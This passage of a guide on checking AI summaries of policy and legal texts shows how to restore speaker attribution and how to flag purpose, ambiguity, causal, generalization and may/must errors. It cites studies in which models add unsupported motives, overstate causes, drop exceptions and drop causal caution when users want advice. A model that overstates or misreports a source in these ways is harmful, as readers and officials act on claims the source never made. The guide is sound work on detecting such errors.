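The current rate of attribution loss in policy summaries is therefore unknown. It may well be below 6% of answers for a good model working from a single document. But someone about to rely on a particular summary can check directly whether the sentence they plan to quote still names its speaker, which matters more to them than the average.

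### Finding the speaker and restoring the name

The check is to take each evaluative or contested sentence in the summary, find out who says it in the source, and put the name back. An invented example shows how it goes. Suppose the Agency consults on its emissions reporting rule and publishes a report with this passage:

> Several operators said the reporting form would take a week to complete. The Harbor Air Group, a residents' association, called the exemption for small operators "a gift to the worst offenders". The Agency does not expect the exemption to raise emissions.

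A model summarizes it like this:

> The reporting form takes a week to complete. The exemption is widely seen as a gift to the worst offenders, but it will not raise emissions.

The first step is to mark the sentences that need checking, including any that praise or blame, predict, explain a cause, or state something that another party in the document disputes. It also helps to search for phrases with a missing or anonymous subject, such as "is seen as", "is considered", "critics" and "widely". Both sentences here need checking. The first is an estimate from people who would rather not fill in the form, though it reads like a plain fact.

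The next step is to find the passage behind each claim and read upward until you see who made it. The name may be in the same sentence, at the top of the paragraph or in a heading two pages earlier ("Submissions of the applicant"). The EBU's journalists reported that working through a single answer could take hours, largely because they had to hunt for sources. Checking claims against one document should be much faster.

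| Claim in the summary | Speaker in the source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The form takes a week | Several operators | "Several operators said the form would take a week" |
| "Widely seen as a gift" | The Harbor Air Group | Name the group and delete "widely" |
| "It will not raise emissions" | The Agency | "The Agency does not expect it to raise emissions" |

The repaired summary reads:

> Several operators said the reporting form would take a week to complete. The Harbor Air Group, a residents' association, called the exemption "a gift to the worst offenders", while the Agency does not expect it to raise emissions.

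It is 12 words longer. Three of those words, "a residents' association", describe the speaker and are worth keeping because most readers won't have heard of the group. When one speaker makes several points in a row, a single attribution at the start can cover them all, which avoids most of the clutter that relaxed newsrooms complain about.

"Said" is nearly always a safe verb for attributing an opinion. "Claimed" suggests that the speaker is wrong and "pointed out" that the speaker is right, so either can bring back the editorializing that the checker has just removed. The verb should also keep the speaker's level of confidence, since "the Agency does not expect" is weaker than "the Agency has ruled out".

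For a long or disputed document, a simple log of attributions may be worth keeping. The columns Santa Clara University suggests for news stories would work with little change: the statement, the source's name, the type of source, the person's title, and the justification for using the source. A second reader can then review the attributions without repeating the search.

Sometimes the checker can't find a named speaker for a claim. If the claim is in the document's own voice, the summary should name the body that issued the document. If the document attributes the view to someone unnamed, the summary should keep the document's wording, such as "one respondent". If the claim isn't in the document, the model added it, and the checker should delete it or label it as interpretation. Attributing it to a plausible person would make the mistake harder to notice.

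## Checking claims about purpose, intent and disputed meaning

Readers often can't identify the source of a claim about purpose. "The law aims to punish polluters" may come from a clause, a minister's speech or the model's own inference, and the sentence reads the same whichever it is. Disputed words cause a similar problem, because rewording the text can leave only one of their possible meanings.

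### Stated, attributed and inferred purpose

The emissions clause in the earlier example gave no purpose. Suppose a later version of the law opens with "The purpose of this Act is to improve public information about emissions", and the bill's sponsor told the chamber it would "make the worst plants clean up". A reader who notices that small operators are exempt until 2029 might also conclude that the drafters wanted to give small firms time to prepare. A summary could mention all three purposes, but each needs different wording.

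| Kind of purpose | Where it comes from | Wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The text of the law | "The law's stated purpose is to improve public information about emissions." |
| Attributed | A sponsor, minister or agency | "The sponsor said the law would 'make the worst plants clean up'." |
| Inferred | Whoever writes the summary | "We think the delay gives small firms time to prepare. The law gives no reason for it." |

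The word "stated" matters even when the law has a purpose clause, because the clause gives the purpose that the legislature agreed to publish, and some members may have had others. An inferred purpose needs a label and supporting evidence, and is usually better left out of a short summary.

American bills can state a purpose in several places, and the Congressional Research Service guide to federal legislation explains how they differ. Findings describe the circumstances that prompted the bill. A declaration of policy sets out general goals or a political position, and a "sense of Congress" provision expresses an opinion that courts generally treat as unenforceable. European Union laws give their reasons in recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the first article.

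Passages like these rarely create rights or duties, and even courts have misread them. In 1993 Congress passed a resolution apologizing for the overthrow of the Kingdom of Hawaii. Hawaii's supreme court later blocked a sale of state land, citing the resolution's "whereas" clauses as proof that Congress had recognized native Hawaiians' claims to the land. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because those clauses only described history. A summary of the resolution should therefore keep the "whereas" clauses separate from the provisions with legal effect.

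### Why a bill's short title proves little

The short title is the name people use to cite a law, such as the Clean Air Act. It may be weak evidence of purpose, even though it becomes part of the law on enactment. According to the Congressional Research Service guide, drafters choose short titles for ease of reference or for effect, and often pick words whose initials spell something. An example is the 2003 Prosecutorial Remedies and Other Tools to end the Exploitation of Children Today Act, or PROTECT Act. Justice Antonin Scalia called that title "unlikely" in a 2008 opinion and referred to the law as "the Act" instead. Sponsors also have a reason to choose a name that is awkward to vote against.

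If the emissions law were called the Healthy Neighborhoods Act, a model could easily write that it "protects residents' health", although the clause only lets the Agency require reports. The summary can use the title as a name, as in "The Healthy Neighborhoods Act lets the Agency require emissions reports", without treating it as a description of what the law does.

A federal bill also has a long title, a one-sentence description at the top. It doesn't become part of the law, and parliamentary maneuvering sometimes leaves it with little connection to the bill's contents. But titles can still be useful evidence. When Mississippi argued that one of its laws regulated abortion and did not ban it, a federal district court pointed to the law's full title, which contradicted the state's account by including the words "To Prohibit Abortions After 15 Weeks' Gestation".

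### Whether a legislature has a single intent

Lawyers dispute whether "Congress intended" describes any fact about the past. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, cites the argument that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Its 535 members can vote for the same words for different reasons, and most will never have thought about the exact situation that later reaches a court.

The two main schools of American judges both respond by constructing an "objective" intent. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the law, while textualists ask what a reasonable English speaker would mean by its words. Brannon illustrates the difficulty with a rule that lawyers have argued over for decades, "No vehicles in the park". A purposivist might say the rule allows a city to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial, because a parked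 truck endangers nobody, while a textualist might say the rule forbids it, because a truck is a vehicle wherever it stands.

A summary that states what Congress intended may therefore take a side in a legal argument. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 shows the risk. In 2002 the Supreme Court unanimously read the Act's definition of disability as demanding, partly because the Act's findings would have counted far more disabled Americans if Congress had wanted a broad definition. In 2008 Congress amended the Act and expressly rejected that reading. Even this doesn't settle what members wanted in 1990, since the membership of Congress had changed by 2008.

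A summary should replace "Congress intended" with the actual source, as in "the committee's report explains" or "the Supreme Court held in 2002". Some judges give committee reports more weight than floor speeches by members who did not sponsor the bill, so a summary shouldn't present one member's speech as the legislature's view.

### The motive that ChatGPT added to a TikTok ban

In the tests by Hagar and colleagues, one ChatGPT answer explained a possible TikTok ban as retaliation by U.S. lawmakers for China's own policies. The document ChatGPT cited contained no such claim. This was one of the errors the researchers graded as alarming.

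The motive is easy to believe because China does block many American apps and governments often retaliate. It fits the story a reader expects, which Hagar and colleagues give as one reason such errors are hard to spot. The citation probably made the claim more convincing to anyone who didn't open the document. The answer also attributed a single motive to "U.S. lawmakers", although they didn't need to share one.

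A reviewer can check a sentence like this by looking for words that signal a purpose, such as "aims to", "in order to", "in response to" and "because", and finding the source passage that supports each one. If no passage gives the purpose, the model inferred it.

### How a paraphrase settles an ambiguity

Now suppose that the emissions law also contains this clause:

> An operator must notify the Agency without delay of any significant increase in emissions.

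A model summarizes it as "Operators must notify the Agency without delay of any large increase in emissions". The only important change is from "significant" to "large", which is a fair synonym in ordinary conversation.

A clause might require plants to report a "significant" increase in pollution, and an AI summary might replace "significant" with "large". If a small plant goes from 10 tonnes a year to 12, its pollution rises by 20%. If a big plant goes from 10,000 tonnes to 10,200, its pollution rises by 2%, but the extra amount is a hundred times as much. The small plant has the stronger duty to report if "significant" refers to the percentage, and the big plant does if it refers to the amount. The word could also refer to the effect on people living nearby, which depends on the chimney, the wind and the chemical. "Large" leaves the first two readings open but drops the third, so a resident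 who read the summary wouldn't know that the clause might be about health.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, and "significant" has both problems. A term is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, and "significant" could refer to a percentage, an amount or an effect. It is vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Measuring the rise as a percentage would remove the ambiguity, but someone would still have to decide whether 9% is significant.

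Legislatures often use vague terms on purpose. According to Brannon, they may do so to reach a compromise, to cover situations that nobody can foresee, or to let an agency work out the details. A model that replaces a vague term with a more definite one makes a choice that the legislature left to somebody else.

### Ambiguity collapse and its risks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about it. They blame this partly on training, which rewards a single confident answer and penalizes hedging. The way people use chatbots adds to the problem, since a short question usually gets one polished reply.

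People also resolve ambiguities, as a court does when it decides what a word means. But the court gives reasons under its own name, and the losing side can often appeal. A model usually offers no such procedure. It also answers huge numbers of people, who may treat its reply as final where they would have argued with a colleague.

The paper lists nine risks at three levels. Here is what each might look like if an office relied on the "large increase" summary:

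| Level | Risk | With the emissions clause |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | Officials never discuss what "significant" should cover |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Junior staff get less practice at reading statutes |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | The model chooses a meaning before the Agency or a court does |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | The health reading disappears, and so do the borderline cases |
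| Output | Normative smuggling | A choice that favors some parties looks like neutral rewording |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | Guides and news stories copy "large" until it becomes the usual reading |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different offices' models all choose the same word |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Two departments use "significant" in different senses without noticing |
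| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | Readers come to expect one clear answer for every term |

The output risks matter most to someone checking a single summary, because they are visible on the page. The ecosystem risks would take years to develop, and the paper is conceptual, so it gives examples of them but no measurements. Readers don't need three interpretations of a word like "annual", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful.

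One of their examples does involve a real law, which required an Iowa school district in 2023 to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. A yes or no from the model hides that a text such as the Bible is a borderline case.

### The case for asking a model what the law means

Some judges and scholars think language models can help with disputed terms. The best-known example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the term and described the experiment in a 2024 concurring opinion.

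Newsom starts from a common legal test: how ordinary people would understand the words. He argues that models might predict ordinary usage better than a judge with a dictionary because they train on an enormous range of writing, down to "gossip rags and comment threads". In a later case, he described models more modestly, as an aid alongside traditional tools.

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make a similar case for contracts. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, reports that supporters expect better quality, because models draw on more language than any judge and may be more objective. Supporters also expect lower costs. Others add that a model could limit "dictionary shopping", in which a judge searches dictionaries for a definition that supports the desired answer.

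These are serious arguments. The current methods aren't very scientific either, and surveying the public about every disputed word would be slow and expensive.

### How far the answers moved

Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that supporters have two gaps to close. The reliability gap is whether the method gives the same answer twice, and the epistemic gap is whether it measures what supporters say it measures. They compare the epistemic gap to estimating the sun's temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. The survey could be large and perfectly repeatable and still reveal nothing about the sun. When they re-examined supporters' own examples, they found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the output dramatically, often by enough to alter the outcome of a case.

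Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both gaps on a larger scale in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, each of which depended on the meaning of a term, to 15 models. The models were GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways while keeping the facts the same. The simplest wording was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the options, inserted "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Across 138 scenarios and 15 models, only nine of the 2,070 sets of nine answers were unanimous. Adding "not" to an agree-or-disagree statement shifted the share of "covered" verdicts from Meta's Llama-70B by more than 40 percentage points. The scenario barely affected the verdicts of six models,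 which each gave the same answer to the simplest question at least 92% of the time.

The figure of nine in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they were. One of the wordings was a double negative ("do you disagree... John is not covered"), which the researchers admit is hard for people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. But even after the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

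The team compared the models' answers with existing answers from about 1,340 Americans, roughly 30 per scenario. GPT-4 did best, and on the simplest wording its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.60). With a cut-off chosen using the human data, those probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

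Some of GPT-4's misses were strange. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint isn't water.

Models did better in a study by Eric Martínez, which Purushothama and colleagues describe. Martínez used terms from real American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them. He concluded that models could track public consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues respond that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no warning. Both conclusions can be true, because a tool can match the courts and still be wrong too often to rely on.

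Newer models also seem less sensitive to wording. In a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5 with reasoning on was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't match people's closely. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) tested three frontier models on legal problems rewritten in lay language, in either a calm or a distressed tone. Sensitivity varied by model, and at least one was almost unaffected.

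### What the experiments imply for summaries

The models in these experiments had to decide whether a term covered particular facts, not summarize a text. A model summarizing the emissions clause can copy the word "significant" without deciding what it covers. So the results don't show that one paraphrase in six is wrong, or that models can't report a clause accurately.

They do show that a confident paraphrase is poor evidence of what a disputed term means. If rewording a question can change a model's verdict on a term, rewording a request may also change the word the model substitutes for that term. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in a case could keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. A campaigner could do the same with a summary, and the finished text wouldn't show how many versions came before it.

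Greater consistency solves only part of this problem. A model that always turns "significant" into "large" is consistent, but it leaves out the health reading every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models may be more troubling than disagreement, because it makes one reading look like the only one.

Disagreement between a model's answers can help show where wording needs checking. In one content-moderation system, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. A checker could similarly ask for several summaries of a clause and compare the words they use for its key term. The term needs attention if one summary has "large" and another has "harmful", but the checker still has to read the clause even if every summary has "large".

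Even a model that matched public opinion exactly wouldn't settle every dispute over a word's meaning, because a statute may use the word in a technical sense or let an agency define it. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn against relying on chatbots to resolve such questions but see a responsible role for them alongside other tools. For a summary, a chatbot could sensibly suggest possible readings that a person then looks for in the documents.

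### Quoting the term and naming who holds each reading

A summarizer should check whether the law defines a term before treating it as disputed. A statutory definition normally overrides everyday usage, and according to the Congressional Research Service guide, a bill amending an older law may rely on a definition in that law. If the law defines "significant", the summary should use that definition.

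If the law doesn't define a term, the summary should put the law's own word in quotation marks and list the readings that the text allows and that would change the result for somebody. The two plants above are a quick way to test whether readings differ in their results. If two readings give the same answer in every realistic case, the summary doesn't need both.

Finally, find out who holds each reading. Suppose the search turns up the following:

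| Reading of "significant" | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of 10% or more in a year | The Agency | Draft guidance |
| Any rise that harms neighbors' health | The Harbor Air Group | Consultation response |
| Only a rise that breaks a permit limit | The operators' trade association | Consultation response |

The summary then becomes:

> Operators must notify the Agency without delay of any "significant" increase in emissions, a term the law does not define. The Agency's draft guidance sets the threshold at 10% in a year. The Harbor Air Group, a residents' association, would count any rise that harms neighbors' health. The operators' trade association would count only a rise that breaks a permit limit.

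The order matters a little. The Agency comes first because it enforces the rule, but a court's ruling would come before the Agency's guidance. The word "draft" has to stay because the threshold may change.

If there is room for only one sentence, the summary should keep the quotation marks and the phrase "a term the law does not define", and leave out the list. If nobody has taken a position yet, the summary can name whoever will decide, such as the Agency or the courts. If a reading comes from the checker or the model and nobody in the documents holds it, the summary can include it only as the summarizer's own suggestion.

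## Checking claims about cause, scope and legal force

A summary can quote every disputed term correctly and still mislead through the small words around those terms. The pairs below come from an invented law on rented housing and an invented evaluation of the pilot scheme that preceded the law.

| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation to cause | "Complaints fell by 12% in the districts that held inspections." | "Inspections cut complaints by 12%." |
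| Forecast to cause | "The department expects inspections to reduce complaints." | "Inspections reduce complaints." |
| Limited finding to general rule | "Most tenants in the pilot reported faults within a week." | "Tenants report faults within a week." |
| Permission to duty | "The council may inspect a licensed property." | "The council must inspect licensed properties." |
| Dropped exception | "The council may enter unless the tenant objects in writing." | "The council may enter." |
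| Duty to advice | "The landlord must repair a heating fault." | "Landlords should repair heating faults." |

Each of these edits could change what somebody does. Complaints may have fallen for another reason, such as a repairs grant to the same districts. If so, a council that copied only the inspections would not see the fall it expected. "Tenants report faults within a week" drops "most" and "in the pilot" and turns a past result into a general rule in the present tense. A minister could cite it to justify a national one-week reporting deadline. A tenant who reads "The council may enter" won't learn about the right to object.

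Skimming rarely catches such changes, because the topic, the parties and the figures are all correct.

### From correlation to cause

Evaluation reports and impact assessments often cite cross-sectional studies, which collect data at a single point in time. Such studies can show that two things go together, but generally not that one causes the other. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* gives an example from research on students, in which the careful version is "participants who used social media more reported slightly higher anxiety scores" and the overstated one is "social media use causes increased anxiety".

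Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and three colleagues at that university published a large study of the problem in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The technology news site Silicon Canals describes it in detail. The team first used a language classifier on 194,631 cross-sectional articles in the social sciences and found that 46% used causal language about their results in the title or abstract. The share rose from about 20% in 2000 to over 60% in 2024. A policy document that cites this literature may therefore overstate a cause before any AI reads it. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful to the document, but it should attribute the claim to it.

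The team then tested how people and an AI model summarize such research. They took 28 real abstracts with causal wording and made three other versions of each. The first used only the language of association. The second kept the original wording and added a note that the study was cross-sectional and couldn't establish a cause on its own. The third had the note plus feedback, labeled as coming from an AI, on the problems of interpretation. American graduates each summarized one version, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarized them too.

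| Version of the abstract | People's summaries with a causal claim | GPT-4.1's summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Association only | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original plus note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original plus note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The 89.8% is the most worrying figure, because those abstracts made no causal claim for GPT-4.1 to repeat. People also added causes in about half of their summaries of the same texts. The two experiments addressed different questions, so the columns can't be used to rank people against machines. The summaries were also coded by another classifier, not a human. Still, the note helped GPT-4.1 far more than careful wording did. Someone asking a model to summarize an evaluation could try adding one sentence on how the evaluators collected their data.

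In a follow-up, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 100 articles each under four prompts. Every model made unhedged causal claims at a higher rate than the abstracts did when asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, and also when asked about real-world significance. Both are ordinary requests for a public summary of a policy. A prompt that asked for caution lowered the average rate to 5.0%, though Silicon Canals notes that, according to the paper's main text, GPT-4.1 didn't improve. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference.

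The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), also reports that models removed hedges. A checker should therefore look at words like "may", "suggests" and "appears to" as well as the causal verb. "Inspections may reduce complaints" already implies more than the pilot showed, and removing "may" presents the effect as established.

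### From a limited finding to a general one

The main study of overgeneralization, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

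Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts. The researchers took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and 100 from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length medical articles. For each article, the researchers also had a human expert's summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

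Two coders classed each text as "generalized" if its results included at least one of these:

- A generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". "Parental warmth is protective" is one.
- A result in the present tense. "Was safe" describes the patients in a trial, while "is safe" extends to patients now.
- A recommendation. One abstract stated that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that those communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

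Texts with none of these were "restricted". A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Some changes in AI summaries are easy to miss. An abstract on women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers who compared the two texts listed this as a change of tense, but it also turned an association into a causal claim.

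The table shows, for the 100 medical abstracts, how many texts had a generalized conclusion. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
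| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, a range calculated after subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had a generalized conclusion. The paper's abstract gives this range right after the words "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but the 26% is DeepSeek's result with the simple prompt. With the accuracy prompt, the range for those three models was 60% to 73%.

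Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall (odds ratio 1.90), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. A third prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, had no significant effect overall.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting, so the advice is mostly useful to offices that build their own tools.

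Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might well have overgeneralized more often.

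Odds ratios like these can sound more dramatic than the underlying counts. LLaMA 3.3's odds of a generalized conclusion were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but 89 of its summaries had such a conclusion, about four and a half times as many as the 20 abstracts that did. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 generalized summaries, twice the number in the abstracts, and narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

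In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but is cautious about its conclusions, and he notes that it defines overgeneralization very specifically. Under that definition, changing "was associated" to "is associated" can count as overgeneralization even if the finding holds for everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalizations are justified, and they didn't judge whether the ones they counted were. But they have a good case that the original wording is the right standard when a reader asked only for a summary, because that reader can't see how strong the evidence is and depends on the researchers' choice of words.

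### What carries over to policy documents

Peters and Chin-Yee tested scientific texts, so their percentages don't apply to statutes. Two of their three signs, the present tense and claims about a whole category, hardly work on statutes. Laws state general rules, so a sentence like "An operator must submit a report" already has both. The equivalent mistake in summarizing a statute is to drop a limit on the category, as the bad summary of the emissions clause did with "all facilities".

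The results are more relevant to policy documents that report research. Like a medical abstract, an evaluation of a pilot reports a result in the past tense for a particular sample and period, and a summary can drop those limits in the same way. This could still happen more or less often than in medicine.

The models are also old by now. No one appears to have repeated the study directly on 2026 models, and the nearest substitute is the five-model test of causal claims by Isch and colleagues. Its result for caution looks better than the result for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's work, but the two studies used different prompts and models and counted different errors. An office could run the same comparison on 20 or 30 of its own evaluation reports to see how its own model behaves.

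### From "may" to "must", and back

There is much less evidence on legal force. No published study appears to have counted how often AI summaries of statutes change "may" to "must" or omit an "unless".

The closest study, *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), covers plain-language explanations of 60 articles of Vietnamese law. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 each explained every article twice, for a total of 480 explanations. Five law students marked the errors, two working independently on each explanation, and settled disagreements as a group.

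| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out an exception or limitation | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Left out a core condition, right or duty | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Oversimplified and lost a legal nuance | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |

The models differed widely on most kinds of error but dropped exceptions at almost the same rate. Even Grok-1, which never left out a core element, left out 21 exceptions. The four models made 85 such errors in total, affecting at most 18% of the explanations. Le chose difficult articles, many with several exceptions, and also asked for a practical example, so summaries of ordinary clauses might drop fewer. All four models have since had successors. Even so, dropped exceptions deserve a separate check, because the model with the fewest errors overall in this test did no better on them than the others.

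Individual examples show other ways that legal force and scope can change. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a model that turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation when translating legal text into formal rules. This happened with an early version of the prompt and didn't recur with later ones. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes problems that include exaggerating users' rights, inflating companies' obligations and leaving out exceptions to rules on keeping data.

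*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a model's rewrite of a news article about an Arizona abortion bill. The original article distinguished a "genetic abnormality" from a "severe fetal abnormality", two conditions the bill treated differently. The rewrite added the word "fetal" to the first, making it "fetal genetic abnormalities". This led other models, answering a question from the rewrite, to misidentify which abortions the bill made a felony.

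Synonyms can also change scope. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) notes that "automobile" and "vehicle" mean the same thing in conversation, but that in Quebec law a vehicle can be human-powered. A summary that replaces "automobile" with "vehicle" would extend a rule about cars to bicycles. The paper defines preserving legal meaning as conveying the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law, which is a good standard for policy summaries too.

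Rewording can weaken a duty even if the word "must" remains. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a set of altered legal texts for testing models, changes "must comply with local zoning laws" to "must make reasonable efforts to comply". A contractor who tried and failed to comply would break the original rule but could satisfy the altered one.

A second model asked to grade the summary may not catch these changes. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as swapping "must" and "may", and asked a DeepSeek model to rate out of ten how well each edited sentence kept the legal meaning. The average rating was 4.72 when "must" had become "may" and 8.02, which most people would take as a pass, when "may" had become "must".

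Baral concludes that the model judged how severe a change was instead of whether the two sentences had the same legal effect. It may have treated an added duty as harmless and a lost one as dangerous, but the added duty is the expensive mistake for a landlord or plant manager who has to comply. The test covered only one model judging deliberate edits in French, so the scores show what a reviewer might miss but don't measure how often summaries go wrong.

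Research on how often models use words of duty doesn't show whether their summaries keep the legal force of the source either. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human writing in stories, essays and answers to questions. The AI texts used "should" and "have to" less often than the human texts, but "must" and "cannot" at least as often. These texts had no source clauses to check against, and a model could use "must" as often as people do and still put it in the wrong sentence.

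### Why models overstate

Researchers have suggested several explanations, and the evidence for them varies.

The simplest explanation is that models learned the habit from people. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may inherit broad claims from the texts they train on, since human experts also generalize too far. The rise in causal language in social science abstracts fits this explanation, as would training on popular summaries, which leave out limits to save space. But testing it properly would require training similar models with and without such texts, which none of these studies did.

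Peters suggests another explanation in the same piece, which is that the people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. A summary with three conditions in every sentence is tiring to read, so raters might mark it down and the model would learn to leave conditions out. Peters and Chin-Yee found some support for this in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview and overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single model that differs from the others in many other ways.

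Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested a related prediction on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6). Each model received the same statistics in two settings, one calling for academic scrutiny and the other for practical advice. All six scenarios involved organizations adopting AI, and in each the evidence was too weak to establish a cause. The models withheld a causal judgment in 92% to 100% of the academic trials but in only 7% to 18% of the advisory ones. When Okumura asked them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases.

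So these models could recognize a weak causal claim but often didn't mention it when someone wanted advice. This supports the idea that a wish for helpful answers leads to overstatement, but Okumura didn't examine training or ask for summaries. The finding is most relevant to briefings that combine a summary with a recommendation. It may be safer to ask for the summary first and the advice in a separate request.

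Models may also treat broad statements, or generics, as stronger evidence than people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate one-sentence research findings. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The study tested how models respond to generics, so whether this explains why models write them is still a guess.

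The reason asking for accuracy backfired is even less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the request to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but add that nobody has tested whether the same effect occurs in models.

### Comparing the words one by one

A checker doesn't need to know the cause to find the errors. The method is to list every modal verb, condition, exception, date and causal verb in the source, and then find what became of each one in the summary. Suppose that the explanatory statement for the invented housing law contains this passage:

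> From 1 April 2027, the council may inspect a licensed property unless the tenant objects in writing. If a tenant reports a heating fault, the landlord must repair it within 14 days of the report. In the 2024 pilot, complaints fell by 12% in the six districts that held inspections.

A model summarizes it as follows:

> The council must inspect licensed properties, and landlords must repair heating faults within 14 days. Inspections reduce complaints by 12%.

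| Item to list | Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | "From 1 April 2027" | none | Lost |
| Modal verb | "may inspect" | "must inspect" | Permission became a duty |
| Exception | "unless the tenant objects in writing" | none | Lost |
| Condition | "If a tenant reports a heating fault" | none | Lost |
| Modal verb | "must repair" | "must repair" | Same |
| Time limit | "within 14 days of the report" | "within 14 days" | Starting point lost |
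| Limits of the finding | "In the 2024 pilot", "six districts" | none | Limited result became general |
| Causal verb | none ("fell") | "reduce" | Cause added |

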